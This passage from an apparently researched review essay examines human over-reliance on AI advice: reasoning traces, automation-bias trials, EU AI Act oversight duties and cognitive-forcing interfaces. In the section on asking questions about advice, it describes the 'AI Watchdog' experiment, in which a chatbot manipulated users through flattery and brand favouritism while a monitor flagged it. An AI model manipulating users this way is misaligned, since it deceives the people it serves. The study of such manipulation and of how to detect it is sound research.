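The paper's results fit its abstract poorly. According to the abstract, reasoning traces and one-sided explanations made people accept more answers, right or wrong, and only two-sided explanations made people better at telling them apart. But the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. Reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. They tied with two-sided explanations for the best accuracy and were marginally ahead on *d′*. Only one-sided explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, and the increase was larger for right ones.

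Palod and colleagues explain the first of these results by noting that people who know little about the subject can't judge an answer without an explanation. This is surely correct, but it also means that every kind of explanation gave them something useful to judge the answer by.

In the table, people who saw two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers least often, 46.9% of the time compared with 54.2% for people who saw only the answer. But the main text reports no significance tests, and each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. People who said they could not solve a problem were right 58.9% of the time with the trace, 56.7% with the two-sided explanation and 46.7% with the answer alone, but these differences rest on even fewer judgments.

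The method resembles considering the opposite, which reduced bias in Lord and colleagues' experiments, except that the model supplies the objections. Its value depends on whether those objections are stronger when the answer is wrong. In the example Palod and colleagues give, the answer to an integral is right, and the case against it lists mistakes someone might have made, such as mishandling a substitution, without identifying any in the actual solution. Such objections could accompany almost any answer, so they work much like a general warning.

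Reasoning traces may have helped people judge answers partly by being hard to follow. When people found a trace helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers correct, and 55.8% of their judgments were right. When they did not, they judged only 35.6% of the answers correct, and 66.7% of their judgments were right. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful sign that the answer is wrong, and a clear summary could remove that sign. People's judgments in this experiment were less accurate with summaries than with full traces, although this difference too is small.

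### Finding the flaw in a chain of reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested directly whether people notice errors in a model's reasoning. Whether they accept the model's answer doesn't settle this, because a person can reject a wrong answer without finding the mistake, or find a mistake and accept the answer anyway. Each of 800 people saw a picture and a short description of a moral situation, along with a model's verdict and step-by-step reasoning, and had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and edited the rest to omit a key step, contradict itself or include an invented detail.

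| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| With an omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| With a contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| With an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound reasoning, so the 39.4% figure overstates how often they noticed omissions. It makes sense that omissions are harder to notice than contradictions, because the reader has to know what should have been there, whereas both halves of a contradiction are in the text. Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the unedited reasoning of six models. And their participants were asked about errors, which most chatbot users are not.

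A confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt", cut the odds that people would report an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. It left their trust and their agreement with the verdict almost unchanged, so asking users how much they trust a system would have missed the effect. The 39% estimate averages over sound and flawed reasoning, so confident phrasing may have made people less inclined to report errors in general without making them worse at recognising them.

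People who agreed with a verdict were also less likely to report an error in the reasoning behind it. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that people judge reasoning by its conclusion, as supporters and opponents of the death penalty did with research. The causation could also run the other way, since finding an error is a good reason to disagree. People's trust still depended partly on the reasoning, falling by almost a full point when it contained a contradiction.

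The layout of the reasoning may matter as well. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a planted error. The most popular format, preferred by 26% of participants, sets out a plan and then carries it out. With it, people located 57.1% of the planted errors and reported errors in 19.2% of the sound reasoning. Only 22% preferred plain step-by-step text, but with it people located 95.5% of the planted errors and reported errors in 7.7% of the sound reasoning.

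The lead in popularity was only two people, and the gap in false alarms only a handful of answers, so neither supports a strong conclusion. A third format, which splits a problem into smaller ones, was as popular as plain text and nearly as good for locating errors (90.5%), though it had the most false alarms (20.8%). Popularity was therefore a poor guide to usefulness, but people didn't consistently prefer the formats that served them badly.

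### When a written reason informs

A written explanation can help people judge an answer only if it tends to look different when the answer is wrong, in a way readers can notice. Almost anyone can notice a contradiction. A careful reader can notice a weak argument about a law-school question, but only someone who knows physics can notice a missing step in a physics solution. Length and confident phrasing usually don't help, because a model can add them to any answer.

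People do not always know which features carry information. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some could also see what the AI concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed. Yet people followed the advice more when they saw the two conclusions agree, and did not become more careful when they saw them disagree.

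Treating agreement as a good sign is sensible, since two independent assessments that match are usually more likely to be right. The experiment removed this link between agreement and accuracy without telling participants. It is more worrying that disagreement had no effect, because participants then had a visible reason to look at the car again. Written explanations made people more accurate in this experiment, but Mishra and colleagues attribute this to people being more willing to follow the AI, which improves accuracy when the AI is right three times out of four.

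Even an informative explanation can do harm if people read it instead of better evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a disputed claim or do more research. Participants could open two documents on which the AI had based its verdict with one click. They overwhelmingly said these documents were the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. When they also had a written explanation, they used the documents less, though they went back to them if the explanation seemed inadequate.

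People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, and those who trusted it less on the evidence. So the people most at risk of accepting a mistake were the least likely to look at the documents that could reveal it. This is a correlation, and people may also have come to trust the AI because they found its explanations good.

An early trial of the same experiment suggests that people's use of the AI depends on the task. When Warren and colleagues asked people whether a claim was true and gave them unlimited time, they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers had to add a time limit and change the question to get people to consider the AI's verdict. Readers may therefore need no explanation when a document is short. For a long document, a pointer to the decisive passage would save time and still let the reader check it, whereas a summary would save time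 only if the reader trusted it without checking.

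## Warnings, AI training and legal duties to be aware of automation bias

If people cannot check every answer an AI gives them, it seems sensible to warn them about automation bias, the tendency to trust such systems too much. Like a warning about anchoring, this tries to reduce a bias by telling people about it. Software companies and employers use this approach, and the European Union has written it into law. Researchers tested it on cockpit automation long before chatbots existed.

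### Simulated flights

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but all the students could see the gauges, which were always accurate.

When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time (an omission error), compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time (a commission error), even though the gauges contradicted it. In a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, Skitka and colleagues suggest that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into looking for other information.

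In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), a later study by the same group, training about automation bias reduced students' commission errors but not their omission errors. One plausible reason is that people have a reason to recall the training when they see a wrong recommendation, but not when an alarm fails to sound. Pairs of students made both kinds of error as often as students working alone.

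Professional pilots did no better. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001), in *Aircrews and Automation Bias*, taught some crews about automation bias and showed some of them prompts to verify the automation's output. Neither measure had a detectable effect.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. This is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate". But the students who learned about automation bias made fewer commission errors, so teaching people about it can still be worthwhile.

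### Being told about failures and meeting them

Telling people that a system can fail may work less well than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). They trained 24 people to run a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. One group was only told that the aid could make mistakes, while the other also saw it make some during training.

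The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information participants checked before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had experienced the aid's mistakes checked more. Overall, participants still didn't check everything, and those who later followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Because the experiment had only 24 participants, it gives stronger evidence that experiencing mistakes changes how much people check than that it stops them from following bad advice.

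Some organisations could arrange such experience. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for "reliance drills", in which an employer periodically tests whether staff are relying on an AI too much.

A run of good advice may make people trust an AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Expertise protected against wrong suggestions much better than most warnings have, but far from completely. No group started with a mixture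 of right and wrong suggestions, so it is unclear how much the initial run of correct ones contributed to the errors.

### Notices that AI can make mistakes

Chatbots commonly display a warning that they can make mistakes. Because the same warning appears beside every answer, it can make readers more cautious but doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt.

In the worked example from the start, the person accepted 85% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice without explanations. Suppose a notice makes this person warier but no better at telling right advice from wrong (*d′* stays at 0.78), so that the two rates fall to 74% and 44%.

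| | Accuracy without the notice | Accuracy with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right in 80 of 100 cases | 76% | 70% |
| AI right in 50 of 100 cases | 62.5% | 65% |

The notice cuts over-reliance by the same proportion in both rows, but it helps only the person with the poor AI. A notice that just makes people suspicious does more harm as AI systems become more accurate.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways of curbing over-reliance, including a disclaimer. They gave 400 people logic questions from the American law school admission test and pictures that called for a numerical estimate. Participants answered alone, saw advice from a language model and then answered again. The measures reduced over-reliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected good advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after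 making a wrong decision about whether to follow the model.

A notice attached to a particular answer could work better if its wording matched the model's internal confidence. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, matching wording to confidence helped people judge answers.

### A trial with AI-trained physicians

A day or two of training should achieve more than a one-line warning. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

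Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to see the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

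| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score. On the same assumption, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was still right in roughly 62% of the cases with planted errors.

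The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had received it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the training prevented nearly half of the harm, but if they would have lost 14, it prevented none. Measuring the training's effect would require four groups, with trained and untrained physicians each split between sound and flawed advice.

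Related trials have the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* involved 60 physicians, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* involved 72. In both, the physicians had already received AI training when they were randomised, because the trials were designed to test something other than the effect of that training.

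Qazi and colleagues attribute the physicians' mistakes to automation bias, but this is also debatable, because by Guo and colleagues' standard, following the advice may have been reasonable. The planted errors were unusually frequent, too. If a system is wrong in one case out of 50, physicians get less practice at catching its mistakes, and trained physicians might miss more of them.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models may help physicians more when the physicians are also trained in AI literacy, the ability to use AI tools well. But this suggestion rests on comparing different trials, and average results can improve even when over-reliance increases.

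### AI literacy and self-assessment

To know when to overrule an AI, people need some idea of how well they are doing. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population that worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points.

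People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, and those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but less precise. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern. These are correlations, and participants rated their own AI literacy, so people who generally think well of their abilities may have overrated both their knowledge and their results. The studies don't show that a course in AI would make anyone's self-assessment worse, but they suggest that a questionnaire about AI literacy is a poor way to choose who should oversee an AI.

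Feedback on actual mistakes looks more useful. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju gave some of their 249 participants a tutorial showing that the AI could be wrong. People who overestimated their own performance had tended to rely on the AI too little, since people who think they are doing well see no need for advice. After the tutorial, they judged their performance more accurately and relied on the AI more appropriately. However, the tutorial may have made reliance less appropriate among people who had underestimated themselves. Giving everyone the same lesson could therefore push some people in the wrong direction, much as a general warning about an anchor can.

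### What EU law requires

Four provisions of the European Union's 2024 AI Act depend on awareness, training or explanation. The Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of certain regulated products or systems for sensitive uses listed in an annex, such as education, hiring and migration. The Act calls those who develop a system "providers" and those who use it in their work "deployers".

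Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the system must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limitations and to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on its output, which the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system.

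Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision that seriously affects them based on the output of certain high-risk systems. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the deployer must provide this explanation, using information the provider supplies under Article 13. The affected person, such as someone refused a job or a loan, receives it after the decision, so it may help them challenge a mistake but comes too late to help the overseer avoid it.

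Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this duty. Providers and deployers must now "support the development" of literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The stated reasons were that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

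The same regulation postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 13 | Providers make high-risk systems transparent to deployers | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
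| Article 14 | Providers enable effective oversight, including awareness of automation bias | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Article 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 2 August 2026 |

The law firm Reed Smith reports in *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* that formal enforcement of the literacy duty began on that date. The right to an explanation kept its original date but probably has little practical effect yet, because it depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems do not apply to the listed uses until December 2027.

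The European Union exempts high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission may also limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to regulated products where other product law gives equivalent protection.

### Criticism of the awareness duty

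In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they raise several objections to how it does so.

Article 14 places the duty on the provider, but at least part of it should fall on the deployer. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the overseer's workload, training, working conditions and accountability, all of which affect automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also address the causes they control.

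Providers may also treat the duty as a requirement to notify overseers of automation bias. A paragraph about it in the manual would arguably enable them to "remain aware" of the bias, but the evidence from cockpits gives little reason to expect that to help much. Giving overseers fewer cases per hour could reduce their errors without making them more aware of the bias, but the article does not clearly require this.

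Another gap is that the awareness duty applies only to high-risk systems. A provider can decide that a system for a listed use is not high-risk if, for example, it only supports an assessment that a person has already completed. Automation bias can still lead people to treat that system's output as the decision.

The duty would be hard to enforce even where it applies, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision does not show that automation bias caused it. A court could order an experiment that recreates the overseer's work, but this would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check what information overseers received, or whether time stamps show that they approved cases too quickly to have read them.

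They suggest that if providers must make awareness effective, automation bias could be evidence that a provider failed. This inference is weak because a provider could raise awareness conscientiously and still see the bias occur. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had 20 hours of training, and bad advice still misled them. A court would need to know how much error remains after good training, and nobody has measured that well.

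There may also be no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which an AI selects candidates for interview. Its provider treats the selection as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the AI picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. If the overseer approves the list, it is hard to tell whether they did so because of automation bias or good judgment.

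Finally, the article mentions only over-trust in AI. People also sometimes reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than a person's, a tendency called algorithm aversion. A provider who wants to avoid fines has a reason to make overseers too suspicious, and the resulting mistakes would harm deployers and the people they make decisions about. Laux and Ruschemeier think lawmakers may have deliberately preferred human mistakes to mistakes that shift power to machines. That preference is defensible when an overseer can stop a wrongful arrest, but less so when the overseer overrules a correct diagnosis.

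### The case for the duty

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, but people who have never heard of the bias have less reason to accept slower work or extra checks. The training that reduced students' commission errors also suggests that awareness can help somewhat by itself. Article 14 also requires other abilities, including understanding the system's limits and being able to override it, so critics who treat the article as relying on awareness alone understate its strength.

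An advantage of the vague wording is that the remedy can change as the evidence does. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the wording may reflect unsettled science. If legislators had required explanations in 2024 as the cure for over-reliance, companies might now have to provide them even where they lead people to accept more wrong answers.

The duty's effect will depend on how courts and standards bodies interpret it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, providers must take measures that reduce automation bias, not merely mention it. The 2026 amendments may slightly strengthen this reading, because legislators added a sentence to Article 4 saying that organisations need not guarantee any level of literacy, but added nothing similar to Article 14. A provider could reply that "remain aware" requires only awareness, and that "proportionate" excludes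 expensive measures.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for human oversight refer to the current state of research, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They consider testing each oversight arrangement a possible gold standard, but doubt that legislators would demand it for every high-risk system because of the cost. A cheaper test might plant a few known errors among an overseer's ordinary cases, as Qazi and colleagues did, and count how many the overseer catches. Including correct answers that look doubtful would also show whether the overseer had become too suspicious. Because such a test would measure behaviour, nobody would have to prove what the overseer was aware of.

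## Interfaces that make people decide, wait or check

A warning about automation bias helps only if people remember it when they are about to accept a wrong answer. Cognitive forcing instead adds a pause or a task to the decision itself, for example by hiding the AI's advice until people have given their own answer. People can still accept bad advice, but it is harder to do so without thinking.

### From medical checklists to AI advice

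The idea comes from medicine, where many wrong diagnoses result from doctors putting the facts together badly rather than from a lack of knowledge. Pat Croskerry described "cognitive forcing strategies" in an emergency medicine journal in 2003. Examples include checklists, "time-outs" in which doctors stop to reconsider a diagnosis, and requiring doctors to rule out an alternative before settling on an answer.

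Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied these methods to AI advice. They cited medical studies in which forcing steps improved diagnoses more than teaching doctors about bias did. They also suspected that people rarely judge an AI's explanations one by one, and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. A forcing step might make people consider each explanation.

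Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that a forcing step changes how much effort people save by accepting an answer unread. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway saves no time by not thinking, so they have less reason to skip it.

### The first test of forcing with AI advice

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 participants pictures of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options each time. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient on three quarters of the questions. On the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

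Some people saw the AI's suggestions immediately, with an explanation of how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. Others got the same explanations with a forcing step. They either answered before seeing the suggestions and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestions, or saw them only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI.

| Finding the main source of carbohydrates | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Explanation with a forcing step |
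|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Interfaces that made people decide, wait or check reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. They also recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that people lost when they saw wrong advice. Even with these interfaces, people would have done much better on those questions without the AI.

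Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those adds just under 5 points to the total. People must therefore have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right, getting roughly 67% of those questions correct instead of 72%. Vasconcelos and colleagues also interpret the experiment as showing less reliance on correct advice.

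These rough calculations from statistically adjusted averages suggest that forcing did more than make people suspicious of the AI's advice in general. It reduced how often people followed wrong advice by about three times as much as it reduced how often they followed right advice. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same changes would have raised accuracy by about 7 points.

The result was weaker for the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement. The forcing steps made people more likely to get both choices right when the AI was wrong (9% against 3%), but over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The three forcing steps did not differ significantly, and the main results combine them, so the experiment can't show whether asking people to answer first works better than making them wait.

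### Who benefits and who objects

People rated the forcing steps as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the AI slightly less and liked the system slightly less, but neither difference was significant. The abstract of *To Trust or to Think* describes a sharper trade-off, in which people gave their worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence for this trade-off is mainly correlational, in that when the AI was wrong, people tended to perform better with systems they trusted and liked less.

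Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among those who enjoyed it more, the forcing interfaces reduced over-reliance from 77% to 57%. Among the others, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found the right ingredient by 21 points in the group that enjoyed thinking and by 17 points in the other group, both significant increases. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who already like to think, and so could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The figures support this only weakly, because the gains differ by 4 points and testing each group separately does not establish that one gained more than the other.

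People who enjoyed thinking also trusted and liked the systems with forcing steps less than the systems without them, while people who enjoyed it less rated the two about equally. If an employer asked the staff who most enjoy thinking whether to keep a forcing step, they might therefore recommend removing it.

### Partial explanations and advice on request

Later experiments had mixed results. Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. In experiments with 264 and 210 people, these reduced over-reliance compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. Perhaps the missing part would have helped people check the answer. If so, an interface should make people think about the evidence without making them reconstruct it.

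*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which forcing steps failed to protect people's decisions from biased AI advice.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of advice more closely in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first of three experiments, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for some pairs and had to request it for others.

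People asked for advice on 27% of the pairs where they had the choice. They followed advice they had asked for more than advice that appeared automatically. They probably asked when they were unsure, which is also when they were least able to judge the advice. When they didn't ask, they avoided more of the AI's mistakes but made more mistakes on pairs the AI had judged correctly. Overall accuracy was about the same either way.

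In the next experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict, but sometimes saw its similarity score for the faces only if they asked. They asked for the score on 12% of the correct verdicts and 20% of the incorrect ones, so they had some sense of which verdicts were doubtful. But the score did not help them act on that sense. After asking for it, they became less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right, and their accuracy on those pairs fell.

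### Advice only after disagreement

In their last experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people judge some pairs of photographs without advice at first. The AI's verdict appeared only if it contradicted their answer, and they could then change their mind. The table compares this with showing the verdict alongside the photographs. The agreement rates and *d′*, the measure of discrimination introduced at the start, are calculated here from the published shares of decisions.

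| | Advice shown with the photographs | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI when it was right | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Final answer agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| *d′* | 2.13 | 2.03 |

When people saw advice that contradicted them, they changed their answer 59% of the time if the AI was right and only 16% of the time if it was wrong. But on 26% of the pairs that the AI got wrong, they had already made the same mistake, so no advice appeared and they had no chance to reconsider.

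With this design, over-reliance fell by one measure and rose by another. The share of all decisions in which people saw wrong advice and accepted it fell from 2.1% to 0.9%. The share in which their final answer matched the AI's mistake, for whatever reason, rose from 2.1% to 2.8%. The first measure better fits the definition of over-reliance, since people can't follow advice they haven't seen. The second matters more to an employer who expects a human check to catch the AI's mistakes.

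Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance, but that people then also use less of the correct advice. This fits the experiments with advice on request better than the last one, in which people rejected correct advice slightly less often. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three. Because the AI was so accurate, it also gave few wrong answers in each experiment, so each could easily have missed a real change in how people handled them.

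### Displaying the AI's confidence

Forcing steps give people time to doubt an answer. A confidence display suggests which answers to doubt, so it could help people tell right answers from wrong ones without much effort, but only if the displayed confidence is lower when the AI is wrong and people understand what it means.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the experiment that tested disclaimers, Bo and colleagues also highlighted words to which the language model had assigned a low probability. The model's advice was wrong about half the time. The table covers only cases in which a person's first, unaided answer to a law-school question differed from the advice.

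| Advice on law-school questions | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With reasoning but no stated answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting significantly reduced over-reliance, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less often, and *d′* rose only slightly. Much of the effect therefore looks like general suspicion of the advice. The highlighted words may not have pointed to mistakes, because a model's uncertainty about which word to use can be high even when its uncertainty about the answer is low. People who saw highlighting also took longer over the advice, rated it less accurate and less helpful, and felt less confident after using it than people who saw the ordinary advice.

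The plain disclaimer, though identical for every answer, was the only change that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, the rate of switching to right advice divided by the rate of switching to wrong advice. Its instruction to verify the information may have prompted some people to reread the question. But the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.04) among many comparisons, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the measure when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Each person also answered only two questions of each kind, too few to show whether people would start to ignore the disclaimer.

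A simpler display shows a single number for the whole answer. In one version of Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the AI stated its confidence as a percentage when it was unsure, but people did no better than with a plain explanation. In Cohen and colleagues' study, showing probabilities appeared to help students catch mistakes on visual puzzles but not on law-school questions.

A model can also express doubt in words. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people follow fewer wrong answers when a model adds something like "I'm not sure, but...", although the effect depends on the phrasing. Such wording takes almost no time to read. But if a model hedges every answer, the hedge becomes another general disclaimer.

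### Evidence without a verdict

An interface can also present information without recommending an answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that this encourages people to weigh different options. It criticises existing forcing designs because they still explain only the machine's decision, which gives someone who favours another option little help in testing it. The paper proposes building support around the hypotheses that people are considering, but it does not test such a design.

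Bo and colleagues tested a limited version of this idea by removing the stated answer and leaving the reasoning behind it. On the law-school questions, this significantly reduced over-reliance. Discrimination appeared to improve, but not by enough to rule out chance.

On the jar questions, people who wanted to know the AI's estimate had to do the last step of the arithmetic themselves. The share who relied on good advice, meaning they moved towards it at all, fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who relied on bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People's ability to tell good advice from bad barely changed (*d′* went from 0.30 to 0.26). Many people seem to have decided that the sum was not worth doing, whether the advice was good or bad.

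People given the jar advice also spent nearly twice as long on it as others spent on an ordinary answer, relative to the time they had taken to make their own first estimates. Much of that extra time went into working out a number that the AI already had, which did not help them judge whether the number was right.

The reasoning in this experiment supported only one answer, even though it did not state that answer. A fairer test would give people information about all the plausible answers.

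### Asking questions about the advice

A question can direct people's attention to a possible flaw without telling them what to conclude. Danry and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, found that people judged the logic of statements more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it told them the reasons. Higher accuracy is a better sign than less agreement with the AI, because it requires people to tell sound logic from unsound.

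The question people are asked to consider can affect how much they over-rely on AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several steps in AI-assisted writing. People who examined a plan's assumptions over-relied on the AI less than people who considered "what if" questions. No other difference in over-reliance between conditions was significant, so there is little evidence that just any question would reduce it.

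Requiring people to reply to a warning in writing can add work without adding protection. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example through flattery or by favouring a particular brand. A separate program monitored the conversation. When it detected manipulation, some people saw a warning, while others saw the warning and had to respond to it in writing.

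Without a warning, people followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time. The warning alone reduced this to 53.7%, but people who also had to write a reply did not do detectably better than people with no warning. The researchers suggest that writing used up attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message, although they did not measure attention. With only 30 people in each group, a moderate benefit could also have gone undetected.

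The warning worked even though people who saw it rarely flagged manipulative messages and reported no greater awareness of manipulation afterwards. By contrast, people who learned about manipulation before the conversation flagged more of it but did not follow it significantly less. Similarly, in trials of bias training, people who were better at recognising a bias were not always better at avoiding it.

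It is unclear whether the warning helped people tell manipulative recommendations from sound ones, because the researchers counted only decisions that followed an attempt at manipulation. A warning that put people off all of the chatbot's recommendations would have produced the same result. The decisions also had no real consequences, and the researchers counted unanswered questions as resistance.

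### Showing people the AI's mistakes

Feedback on errors can teach people how often an AI is wrong, which helps them decide how much to use it overall. It can also teach them where the AI tends to go wrong, which they need to know to judge which answers to reject.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, where a success would earn them 50 cents.

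| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average offer | Value of a try at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

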